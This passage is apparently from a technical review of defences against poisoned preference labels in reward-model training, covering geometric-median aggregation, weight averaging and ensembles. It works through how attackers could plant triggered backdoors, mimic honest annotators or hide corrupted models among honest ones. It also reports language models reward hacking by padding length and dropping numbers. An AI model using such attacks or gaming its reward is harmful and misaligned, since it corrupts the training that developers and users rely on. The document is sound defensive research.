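The random extremes produced the result that RoPoLL emphasises most. On HelpSteer 2, at a rate of 30%, a panel of three models with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 under the geometric median and about 1.45 under the mean, a reduction of 19%. Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 when 30% of its answers were also false. The comparison favours any panel, because a single judge's false answers can't be offset by those of other judges. Still, the panel's error under the mean was only about 0.10 lower than Mistral-Large-3's, and the geometric median lowered it by about another 0.27.

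The ratio of the two methods' errors overstates the geometric median's advantage when judges fail by giving off-scale scores. When each judge failed 40% of the time on HelpSteer 2, the mean's error was 4,951 and the geometric median's was 9.2. Both errors are larger than any possible difference between two answers on a scale from 0 to 4, even with the differences on all five attributes combined. Software that rejected impossible scores would have done better than either method. The geometric median did badly because it tolerates only one failure among three judges, and at this rate two or more fail on 35% of responses.

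When the experimenters added no false answers, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. As a control, they replaced judges' answers with the true scores plus random errors of 0.8 points. The mean then did slightly better than both medians, as theory predicts for unbiased errors. All three methods improved as more answers were replaced, evidently because the noisy scores were more accurate than the judges' answers.

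The experiment's main limitation as evidence about poisoned reward models is that the experimenters created failures by altering the judges' finished outputs, choosing which ones at random for each response. They did not train the judges on separate parts of a dataset or give them false labels. A poisoned model would more likely make the same mistake across a whole topic, and an attacker who corrupted several models could make them agree. The experimenters also did not adapt the false answers to the geometric median or train a language model against the resulting scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the median limits the damage from scattered failures, but it cannot show how many false labels a set of reward models would withstand.

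### Nine judges, two votes

Averaging reduces noise only if the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have correlation γ, the mean of N judges is as accurate as the mean of

N/(1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent ones. This effective panel size can never exceed 1/γ.

| Correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 20 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
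| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

RoPoLL gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the typical range for the correlation between judges, and measured averages of 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. These are correlations between scores, so two judges who made no errors would still have a correlation of 1. A more relevant measure is the correlation in whether judges came within a given distance of the reference score, which was between 0.45 and 0.53. Even this may be too high, since a mistake in the reference makes all the judges look wrong together.

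Other work also suggests that large panels add little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones and that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges gave 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on three tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, and 2.3 to 3.8 when the aim was to predict the distribution of people's answers. Replacing at most two judges could improve both the panel's accuracy and its effective size, so the choice of judges may matter more than their number.

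Better aggregation recovers only part of the loss. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between a real panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers. *From Many Voices to One* reports more encouraging results from modelling the influences that judges share, which reduced aggregation error by up to 25%.

RoPoLL extends its theorem to correlated judges, but the extension guarantees nothing in practice. Its stated probability is positive only if the effective panel size is above 4, and no number of judges can achieve that once the correlation reaches 0.25.

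Using more than three judges can help a panel withstand failures, even when the judges' noise is correlated. If judges fail independently 30% of the time, most of the panel fails on 22% of responses with three judges and on 6% with thirteen. RoPoLL tested panels of one to four judges and found little benefit from the fourth, but a fourth judge cannot help much against corruption because two failures are already half of the panel.

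### Errors that subset reward models may share

In RoPoLL's data, 12 of the 13 open-weight judges rated honesty higher on average than GPT-4 did on UltraFeedback, typically by about 0.4 points, and a median preserves such a shared bias. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a similar problem with 14 judges that approved answers too often. Majority voting reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an answer whenever four judges objected cut it to 2.8%, and a correction based on human-labelled examples cut it to 1.2%. Both remedies depend on knowing the direction of the judges' bias.

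Subset reward models may be even more alike than these judges, because they usually start from the same pretrained network. If that network represents confident answers and correct answers in nearly the same way, every subset model will tend to overrate confident mistakes, whichever labels it receives. This is an inference from how developers build such models, and the studies of judges did not test it. But the subset models learn from different labels, so errors caused by the choice of labels should be largely independent across models.

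A pooled reward model built on the same network would probably have the same weakness, so splitting the data does not cause the shared error. But the shared error makes agreement among twenty models weaker evidence that they are right. A developer can estimate the size of this error by comparing the models' errors on a set of carefully checked labels that none of them trained on.

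## Combining the weights of neural networks

Reward models trained on different feedback subsets usually share an architecture, unlike a panel of different language models, so each weight in one has a counterpart in all the others. A developer could therefore take the geometric median of their weights instead of their scores. The resulting single network would take no more compute to run than one reward model.

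### Robust federated aggregation

In federated learning, devices such as phones train a shared model on data that never leaves them, and a server combines the results. The standard method, federated averaging, takes the mean of the devices' weights. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Krishna Pillutla, Sham Kakade and Zaid Harchaoui replace the mean with the geometric median.

1. The server sends the current model to a random selection of devices.
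2. Each device trains the model on its own data for a few steps of gradient descent.
3. The server computes an approximate geometric median of the devices' weight vectors, in which devices with more data count for more.
4. The median becomes the starting model for the next round.

To protect privacy, the server may see only averages of the devices' vectors. Weiszfeld's iteration works under this restriction because each step is a weighted average. Three steps were enough in the experiments, and they required three times as much communication as plain averaging. Each device computes its own weight in the average, so the method doesn't protect against a device that misreports that weight. This doesn't matter to a developer who trains and combines all the reward models in one place.

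Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui prove that the method converges for least-squares regression, where the model is a weighted sum of fixed features and the loss is the squared error. They assume bounded features, a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum) and corrupted devices that hold less than half of the total weight. The 2022 version of *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* also allows for differences between the devices' data. If the number of training steps per device doubles every round, the expected squared distance from the best weights after T rounds is at most

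D/2ᵀ + C/(1 − 2θ)² × (N × T/2ᵀ + E + Ω²)

D is the initial squared distance, θ is an upper limit on the corrupted share of the selected devices, C is a constant, N measures the noise in the data, and E comes from computing the median only approximately. Ω measures how much the relation between inputs and outputs varies across devices.

Training shrinks the terms with 2ᵀ but not Ω². Ω is zero if all devices have the same relation between inputs and outputs, even if their inputs differ. Similarly, annotators with identical tastes could label different kinds of prompt without harm, but differences in taste would leave an error that training cannot remove. No method can entirely avoid such an error once an attacker is present.

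The theorem also assumes that every device draws fresh data at each step, but a fixed set of labels eventually runs out. If training used 100 labels from a subset of 5,000 in the first round and doubled that number each round, the subset would run out in the sixth.

The 2019 version of *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* includes a simpler bound that does not require convexity, so it can apply to neural networks. The bound limits the geometric median's excess loss to a multiple of r², where r is the distance from the best weights to the furthest honest model. It is useful only if honest training produces similar weights.

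### Experiments on neural networks

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui tested the method on two tasks. A linear model and a convolutional network learned to recognise handwritten characters from 1,000 people, with one device per person. A recurrent network learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with one device for each of 628 roles.

In one kind of attack, the corrupted devices sent weights that reversed the sign of the mean. Plain averaging then diverged in almost every test, while the median still converged. In the other kind, the corrupted devices trained normally on bad data, either photographic negatives or reversed text. The median helped the linear model, but both neural networks did about as well with plain averaging. Poisoned preference labels resemble this second attack, because the attacker controls the training data but not the weights. The experiments are therefore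 weak evidence that a median of network weights would help against poisoned labels.

Without any corruption, the median lowered the linear model's accuracy on handwriting by 1.4 percentage points, according to a later summary of *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when each device kept some parameters of its own and shared only the rest. *Robust and efficient aggregation for distributed learning* (2022) also reports that median-type methods in general need many more participants than the mean to reach the same accuracy when none are corrupted.

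The geometric median has since become a standard point of comparison. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) includes it among three widely used robust methods, and *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) calls it a classical approach. *FedEAT* (2025) applies it to the weights of language models trained by different clients. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) uses it against clients whose data has wrong labels, which is closer to the problem of poisoned preference data. However, its algorithm runs Weiszfeld's iteration on each parameter separately, which gives the coordinate-wise median if each parameter is a single number.

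### Attacks hidden in the honest spread

*SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that most guarantees for robust aggregation assume that honest updates cluster tightly. If honest updates are widely scattered, corrupted models can do harm while being no further from the centre than honest ones.

Suppose sixteen honest models have errors of length r at right angles to one another, and four corrupted models are all at the same point in some other direction. The table shows how far the corrupted models shift the combined model in that direction.

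| Distance of the corrupted models from the honest centre | Shift of the mean | Shift of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 r | 0.06 r | 0.19 r |
| r | 0.20 r | 0.24 r |
| 10 r | 2.00 r | 0.25 r |

The geometric median is far better than the mean at resisting distant corrupted models, but slightly worse when the corrupted models are only about as far away as the honest ones. The four corrupted models lie close together, so they are closer to the median than the honest models are. Weiszfeld's iteration gives closer models more weight, and at distance r each corrupted model gets about 28% more than an honest one.

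A shift of 0.24r can far exceed the variation among honest models in any one direction, because r combines the variation in every parameter. If honest models vary independently by σ in each of a million parameters, r is 1,000σ, so the attacker has moved the median by 240σ in a direction where honest models typically differ by only σ. Relative to σ, the shift grows with dimension in the same way as the error floor for panels of judges. Checking each model's distance from the centre would reveal nothing unusual.

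An attacker who only supplies labels cannot set a model's weights to chosen values, so this calculation is too pessimistic for preference poisoning. But a backdoor only has to change what a model does when the trigger appears, so the necessary change in the weights may well be small compared with the ordinary differences between models trained on different labels.

Attacks are harder to defend against when honest participants differ from one another. *SpectralKrum* gives the example of hospitals whose models move in different directions because their scans reflect their local patients. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) tested robust methods on CIFAR-10 and found that their accuracy dropped towards 10%, the level of random guessing, as the clients' data diverged and the number of attackers rose.

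*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) describes an attack called mimic, in which corrupted participants copy an honest one, giving its data too much influence without sending anything false. If reward models were split by annotator, fake accounts could repeat the answers of a real annotator with unusual tastes. The paper also shows that existing robust methods can fail to converge when data varies between participants, even without an attacker.

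Its remedy is to put the inputs into small random groups, average each group and apply the robust method to the averages. In this setting, the geometric median is insufficient alone but provably robust after grouping. The averages scatter less than the individual inputs, but one corrupted input corrupts its group's average. With four corrupted models out of twenty, grouping in pairs can raise the corrupted share from 20% to 40%, while independent honest errors shrink by a factor of √2. The limit from the geometric lemma then falls only from 1.03r to 0.95r. With five corrupted models, half of the ten pairs could be corrupted, and the lemma would no longer provide a limit.

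### Swapping hidden units

Honest networks can also have very different weights even when they compute the same function. In the earlier network with two hidden units, the weights (1, −1) (arrangement A) and (−1, 1) (arrangement B) give identical scores, but their average, (0, 0), gives every input a score of zero. Whether a network learns A or B depends on its random initial weights.

The geometric median copes with this better than the mean when most models share one arrangement. If eleven of twenty models have arrangement A and nine have arrangement B, the median is exactly A, while the mean is close to the useless halfway point. But an attacker who controls a few models can exploit an even split. If eight honest models have arrangement A and eight have arrangement B, every point on the line between A and B has the same total distance to those sixteen models. Four corrupted models at the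 halfway point then make it the only geometric median. All rewards become zero, although the sixteen honest models agree on every score and the attacker controls only a fifth of the models, well below the breakdown point of 1/2.

The units of larger networks can be ordered in so many ways that separately trained models would almost never share an order, so no order has a majority. If the models are all about equally far apart, their geometric median is close to their mean, and each of its units blends units with unrelated functions. The symmetry that prevents posteriors from having a Gaussian limit therefore also makes this median meaningless. Matching the networks' units before combining them can help, but the match is rarely exact for networks trained on different data.

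### Fine-tuning from one starting point

Reward models seldom start from random weights. If all twenty start from the same pretrained language model, each hidden unit initially has the same function in every model. A short period of fine-tuning changes that function only a little, so the weights remain comparable.

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) interpolated linearly between the weights of pairs of reward models with shared pretraining. The accuracy of each interpolated model was always at least as high as the same weighted average of the two original models' accuracies, a property called linear mode connectivity. According to the research they review, this property fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random starting weights.

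This result matters for the geometric median because the median is a weighted average of its inputs, so if every weighted average of the honest models works well, their median does too. Ramé and colleagues trained both models in each pair on the same labels, so they did not test disjoint subsets. But they cite evidence that the property also holds between models fine-tuned on different tasks, which should be a harder case.

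They took several precautions to keep the models close. All the models started with the same trained final layer, because a random one would distort the features that the language model had learned. The learning rates ranged only from 0.00001 to 0.0001. A single learning rate would be safer for a geometric median, because a model with a higher rate usually moves further from the starting point, and the median would give it less weight for that reason alone.

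Low-rank adapters, which many developers use to save memory when fine-tuning, bring back some of the ambiguity. They leave the original weights fixed and add a learned correction B × A to each weight matrix, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Different factors can give the same product. If both are single numbers, for example, B = 1 and A = 1 give a correction of 1, and so do B = −1 and A = −1. Averaging the two pairs gives B = 0 and A = 0, so the correction disappears.

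A developer can avoid this by taking the median of the products instead of the factors. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 numbers. The median of twenty such products is a weighted average of them, so it has a rank of up to 160 and takes about 1.3 million numbers to store, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix. The developer can also fix the same A in all twenty models and train only B, which leaves just one way to write each correction.

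### Weight-averaged reward models

Of the methods tested so far, WARM (weight averaged reward models) is the closest to taking a median of reward models' weights. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned ten small versions of Google's PaLM language model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. All ten learned from the same preference labels, which came from a larger PaLM model rather than from people. They differed in the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout rate (how often units are randomly switched off during training) and the language model checkpoint they started from. The method ranks the models by accuracy on summaries from other sources and takes the plain mean of the best ones' weights.

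With clean labels, a language model trained against the mean of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. The same AI supplied the training labels and judged the comparisons. Using the mean also delayed reward hacking, which usually starts when reinforcement learning continues for too long.

To test resistance to errors, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and compared averaging the weights of two reward models with averaging their scores.

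- The combined models reproduced between about 45% and 49% of the swapped labels, and averaging the weights reproduced fewer than averaging the scores.
- On the correct training labels, averaging the weights did slightly worse, with both methods at about 90%.
- On summaries from new sources, averaging the weights did better, but all the accuracies were between about 71% and 72%. With clean labels they had been about 76%.

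Averaging weights recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the false labels. It helped more in reinforcement learning. A larger reward model, used as a check, gave higher scores to language models trained against a weight-averaged reward model than to those trained against a single reward model or the averaged scores of two.

Ramé and colleagues explain the difference between averaging scores and averaging weights with a simplified two-layer network in which each training run picks up a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs keeps the feature at strength p, while averaging the weights reduces it to p², because the feature has to be present in both layers. With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore keeps 81% of its strength, while one that only 20% learn keeps 4%. Randomly swapped labels have no common pattern, so a network can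 only memorise them one by one, and different runs memorise different ones.

### Random errors and targeted ones

Unlike randomly swapped labels, the false labels in a targeted attack share a pattern. WARM's reward models were all trained on the same data, so each would see the whole attack. If they all learned the pattern, p would be 1 and averaging would remove none of it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for honest data, since if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, their average probably will too. An attacker who flips labels to favour longer answers is trying to make every model rely on length.

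Training on disjoint subsets could change the result if the false labels fall in only a few of them. If splitting the data by annotator confined a backdoor to four of twenty models, then in the simplified network, averaging the scores would leave the backdoor at 20% of its strength and averaging the weights would leave it at 4%. If a random split taught the backdoor to all twenty models, it would keep its full strength under either method. Ramé and colleagues suggest combining reward models trained on labels from different groups of people, but to add diversity rather than to defend against poisoning, and they leave the idea for later work.

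Unlike the geometric median, the mean has no protection against a model with extreme weights. This difference may matter little against preference poisoning, because a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate is unlikely to produce such a model, whatever the labels. For models trained on clean data and at similar distances from the centre, the mean and the median are nearly the same, so the benefits of WARM should largely carry over to the median. WARM selects the most accurate models, which removes some bad ones but not a backdoored model that remains accurate on ordinary comparisons.

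Few studies have tested median-based merging, and none of the work from 2025 and 2026 described here applies it to reward models. The closest method outside ordinary federated learning comes from medical imaging. *Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging* (2025) merges models trained at separate sites to detect heart defects in fetal ultrasound videos. It computes the geometric median of the models' weights, then takes a new average in which each model's influence falls exponentially with its distance from the median. If a model at a typical distance has half the maximum influence, one ten times as far away has about a thousandth. The method is meant to limit drift and interference between sites, not to defend against poisoning. A corrupted model far from the median would have almost no influence, but one as close to it as the honest models would have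 as much influence as they do.

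## Taking the median of neural reward models' outputs

Taking the median of the models' scores avoids the problem that different weights can compute the same function, and it works for models with different architectures. The scheme below is a derivation with invented numbers, not an experiment. The closest experiments tried to prevent reward hacking by combining reward models all trained on the same labels.

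For a single response, the geometric median of the models' scores is the ordinary median, so the two can differ only when each model has several scores. The developer can pick a reference set of prompts and responses and represent each model by the list of its scores on that set. With 250 prompts and four responses to each, a model becomes a point in 1,000 dimensions, regardless of how many weights it has.

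### Scores on a common scale

The arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt can make a median of raw scores meaningless. Suppose three models score two responses.

| | A, raw | B, raw | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model 2 | −9 | −10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model 3 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Median | −5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Two of the three models score A higher than B, but B's median raw score is 5 higher than A's. Centring corrects this by subtracting each model's average score for the prompt from its scores for that prompt.

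*Helping or Herding?* handles the problem during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each labelled pair. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, instead penalise the squared average score of a training batch. This restrains extreme scores, but offsets on different prompts can still cancel within a batch. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, likewise point out that calibrating a model overall does not remove its offsets on particular prompts.

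Models can also differ in how widely their scores spread. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.20 should mean that 90% of people prefer the higher-scoring response. But longer training stretches the scores, because widening the gap keeps lowering the loss on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Hong and colleagues traced the stretching to the network's last hidden layer. The score is the product of that layer's output and a vector of weights. The vector's length stayed close to 1 during training, while the outputs for preferred and rejected responses moved further apart.

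Dividing each model's centred scores by their standard deviation would give all the models the same spread, but an attacker could exploit this. Suppose honest models favour the better of two ordinary responses by 2.20, and the attacker supplies all the labels in two of twenty subsets. In ordinary comparisons, the attacker picks the better response only 55% of the time, so the two corrupted models learn a gap of 0.20. When the prompt contains a trigger, the attacker picks the harmful response 95% of the time, so these models learn a gap of 2.94 in favour of the harmful response.

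If the reference set contains no triggers, rescaling multiplies the corrupted models' scores by 11. On a triggered prompt, each corrupted model then favours the harmful response by 32. In an equally weighted average, the two corrupted models contribute 3.2 in favour of the harmful response and the eighteen uncorrupted ones contribute 2.0 against it, so the harmful response wins. Without rescaling, the corrupted models would contribute only 0.3. It is safer to compare each model's predicted probabilities with a small set of trusted labels, shrink the scores of overconfident models and never magnify any model's scores.

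### The geometric lemma without Gaussians

Let f and g be two reward models with centred scores, and let the reference set contain N responses. The distance between the models is

‖f − g‖ = √(average over the N responses of (f's score − g's score)²)

This is Euclidean distance in N dimensions divided by √N, so the models lie in a Hilbert space. The same holds if we average over a probability distribution of prompts and responses instead of a finite list. The geometric lemma then applies with its usual constant, whatever the networks' posteriors look like. The honest spread r is measured in scores.

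The median is a weighted average of the subset models' outputs, so the developer can compute the weights once on the reference set and then use them to score any new response.

### Five models and three responses

Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true centred scores of (1, 0, −1). Four honest models give

(1.2, −0.2, −1.0), (1.0, 0.2, −1.2), (1.0, −0.2, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.2, −1.0)

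and a corrupted fifth model gives (−10, 0, 10).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Ordinary median for each response | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Weiszfeld, first round from the mean | 0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Second round | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Third round | 0.91 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Geometric median | 0.93 | 0 | −0.93 |

The mean reverses the order of the responses, and a single Weiszfeld round restores it. After the final round, each honest model has between 21% and 29% of the weight, and the corrupted one has 0.5%. Every honest model is 0.163 from the true scores, so by the lemma the geometric median's error is at most 0.169, and its actual error is 0.054. The ordinary median is exactly right, but only because the honest models' errors are symmetric in this example.

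Now suppose B is the longest response and all five models overrate length, which adds (−0.35, 0.70, −0.35) to each model's scores. The geometric median becomes (0.58, 0.70, −1.28) and the ordinary median (0.65, 0.70, −1.35), so both now rank B first. A shared error of 0.5 has changed the choice, while an error of 9 in one model did not. Afrin and Shihab prove that without outside evidence, nobody can tell a shared error from a real difference in quality, because both produce the same scores.

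### Errors that the average hides

The lemma limits the root-mean-square error over the reference set, but a single response can still have a large error. If 999 of 1,000 scores are exact and one is off by 3.2, the root-mean-square error is only 0.1. In the earlier calculation with score vectors of this length, four corrupted models out of twenty could raise one response's score far more under the geometric median than under an ordinary median.

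Optimisation then favours responses that benefit from such errors. As *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* explains, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength λ gives each response its original probability times exp(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If λ is 0.5, overrating a response by 3.2 multiplies its probability relative to the others by about 600. If λ is 0.1, an error of only 0.5 multiplies it by about 150.

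The reference set may contain no prompts that trigger a backdoor. A corrupted model that behaves well on ordinary prompts will then be close to the honest models on that set, so it gets a normal weight or more. Suppose nineteen honest models have errors of length r at right angles to one another, and the corrupted model has no error on the reference set. Its weight in the geometric median is then about 22%, compared with 5% in the mean. If it adds 20 to the score of any response to a triggered prompt that does what the attacker wants, the combined reward for that response rises by about 4.5. An attacker could reduce the corrupted model's error on the reference set by labelling ordinary comparisons more carefully than honest annotators do.

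The ordinary median does not have this weakness because the developer computes it afresh for every response, so one corrupted model out of twenty can shift it only slightly. The geometric median can have the same advantage if the developer recomputes it for each prompt. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already sample several responses to the same prompt, and the scores of those responses can serve as the vector. The lemma then applies to each prompt separately, and a model counts as corrupted only on prompts where it gives bad scores. Using eight responses per vector instead of 1,000 also leaves much less room for the error to be concentrated on one response. The drawback is that all m models have to score every response during training.

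Recomputing the median does not help if the honest models become unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem that a reward model's accuracy on one distribution of responses does not guarantee its accuracy on the different distribution an optimised language model produces. A developer can sample new reference responses from the current language model, and the lemma still holds for them, but r may be larger.

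Reward models with similar accuracy can disagree a great deal. In *Helping or Herding?*, the accuracy of 25 reward models with 3 billion parameters varied by less than one percentage point on held-out summaries. Yet two models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed scored the same summary highest out of 64 only 43% of the time. Two models with different pretraining seeds did so 26% of the time. All of these models were trained on the same labels, so models trained on disjoint subsets might well agree less.

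Reward models can make severe errors outside their training data. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers in which one had a deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The models preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of pairs overall. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one model preferred the sound answer in only 21% of pairs, and the other seven did so in 40% to 77%. The median of eight models this different might avoid the worst of these failures, but twenty copies of one network, fine-tuned on similar labels, would be more likely to fail on the same inputs.

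### What ensembles achieve under optimisation

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways.

- The mean.
- The worst case, which is the lowest of the five scores.
- The mean minus a constant times the variance of the five scores, so that disagreement lowers the reward.

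A much larger reward model replaced the human judges, supplying the training labels and measuring the final quality. The experimenters flipped 25% of the labels at random. The language model produced up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. With the false labels, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model. When the ensemble averaged its members' scores, quality still began to fall as the number of answers grew. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented this. In reinforcement learning, these two rules needed a small penalty for drift (0.01) to prevent overoptimisation completely. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance.

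Both conservative rules are poor defences against poisoning because, unlike a median, they let one corrupted model rule out any response. In the example with three responses, the worst-case scores are −10 for A, −0.2 for B and −1.2 for C. With the constant of 0.5 that Coste and colleagues preferred, the variance penalty gives −10.9, −0.02 and −8.5. The attacker has failed to promote C but has eliminated A, the best response, so B wins under both rules. Eliminating responses is enough for an attacker who wants a model to refuse harmless requests or never to recommend some product.

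*Helping or Herding?* provides the main evidence on how much quality is lost by using an ordinary median when no one attacks. The next table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the ensemble's choice to an ordinary answer from the starting language model. The ensemble chose from 64 summaries or 32 helpful answers, and its reward models each had 3 billion parameters.

| | Single reward model | Mean of five | Median of five |
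|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, shared pretraining | 85.3% | 87.3% | 86.7% |
| Summaries, separate pretraining | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| Helpful answers, shared pretraining | 77.9% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| Helpful answers, separate pretraining | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.8% |

The median did between 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points worse than the mean, but always better than a single model. Subset reward models normally start from the same network, so the rows with shared pretraining are the relevant ones, and the gains there are small.

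Under reinforcement learning, the median of five large reward models worked about as well as the mean. With reward models of only 220 million parameters, neither prevented reward hacking. When the experimenters weakened the drift penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 on the summarisation task, the larger model's rating of the summaries fell from −0.38 to −1.94 under the median of five models with shared pretraining. It fell to −1.78 under a single reward model, so the median did slightly worse than a single model at the weakest penalty.

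All five models rewarded the remaining failures. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but about half of the language model's answers did after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

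Later work has not solved this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model against the average verdict of four evaluators, one of which was the model itself. The paper reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell while the average verdict kept improving. The evaluators came from four model families built by different developers, so they were more diverse than any set of reward models trained on disjoint feedback subsets would be.

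Afrin and Shihab compared six ways to combine five evaluators to pick the best of 32 answers to each GSM8K problem. Their rules included the mean, the worst case and a disagreement penalty, but no median. About 37% of problems had a correct answer among the candidates, but the mean selected one for 10% of problems, and no rule did reliably better. The test was hard for any evaluator because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt.

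They also derive a limit on how much quality is lost by choosing the highest-scoring of K candidates instead of the truly best one. On average, the loss is at most

2 × √(2v × ln K)

where v measures the size of the combined reward's errors. The formula assumes that errors average out to zero across the responses to a prompt and that extreme errors are rare. It holds for any fixed weights, so it covers a geometric median whose weights come from a separate reference set. Going from 32 candidates to 12,500 raises the limit by 65%. Adding models reduces only the part of v that the models do not share, so a developer cannot offset an ever wider search with ever more models.

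### Accuracy with fewer labels

Coste and colleagues trained every member of their ensemble on all the labels, because models trained on less data perform worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much worse. Duan, Rong and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons from the same collection, starting from two versions of Google's Gemma with about 2 billion parameters.

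| | 40,000 labels | Ensemble, 40,000 labels | 400,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 68.8% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| Second version | 74.5% | 75.1% | 76.6% |

Training on a tenth of the labels instead of all of them lowered accuracy by two to three points, and an ensemble trained on that tenth recovered about one third of the loss. If models trained on ten disjoint subsets recovered no more than this when combined, splitting 400,000 labels would lower accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 points. That estimate is probably pessimistic, because models trained on different labels make more independent mistakes, so combining them should help more.

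Duan and colleagues also offer a way to reduce the loss. Their reward model represents each response with a small number of non-negative features, which discourages it from relying on incidental cues. On the RewardBench benchmark, their model trained on 1,000 labels matched an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. At least on that benchmark, a developer using this method could therefore split 20,000 labels into twenty subsets and still train a model on each that is as good as an ordinary model trained on all of them.

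### Running twenty models, or one

Twenty reward models with 7 billion parameters each take up about 280 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and every one has to score each response that the language model produces in training. Ordinary ensembles reduce the memory and computation needed by sharing most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives each member its own final linear layer on top of a shared language model. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) considers both this design and one that gives each member its own low-rank adapters. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), adapters worked better against reward hacking when researchers compared the two designs.

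Sharing a network between the reward models can destroy the defence. In both papers' designs with separate final layers, the shared network also learns from the preference labels, so a false label in one subset changes the features that all twenty models use, and the attacker no longer needs to corrupt a majority of the subsets. To prevent this, the developer has to freeze the shared network before training on any preference labels, and train only the final layers or the adapters on the subsets.

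If the twenty reward models share frozen features and differ only in their final layers, scoring with all of them takes little more computation than scoring with one, because they share a single pass through the network. If the geometric median uses fixed weights, the twenty layers can be merged into one, because a weighted average of linear layers is itself a linear layer. Twenty adapters save memory but not much computation, because each one changes the network's internal values and so needs its own pass.

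Distillation also produces a single model and, unlike averaging the weights, does not depend on how the subset models store what they have learned.

1. Collect a large set of prompts and responses, including some that the language model writes later in training.
2. Score them with all m subset models and take the median.
3. Train a fresh reward model to reproduce the medians.
4. Train the language model against this student, and repeat the first three steps when its responses have changed too much.

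The summarisation runs in *Helping or Herding?* used 32 responses at each of 20,000 training steps, or 640,000 in total. Scoring them all with twenty models takes 12.8 million evaluations. Distilling the twenty models into a student on 50,000 responses takes one million evaluations, and scoring the 640,000 responses with the student takes another 640,000. The total is then 1.64 million, about an eighth as many.

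The best evidence that a student model can retain such protection comes from language models. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each source of data, combined the copies' predictions token by token, and trained a new student on the resulting text. They assume that a bad source may corrupt every example it contributes. Splitting preference labels by annotator relies on the same assumption.

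In one test, two sources each taught a copy of a model to end its answers with a joke and to begin them with an unwanted word, which differed between the sources. The combination rule kept only the probability that both copies gave to a token. The combined models ended 305 of 320 answers with the joke, the student ended 301 that way, and neither began any answer with an unwanted word. In a harder test, each source transmitted a hidden preference for a different animal through lists of numbers that never mentioned it. The student still included the joke in 86% of its answers, and named the two animals only 0.55 percentage points more often than the original model.

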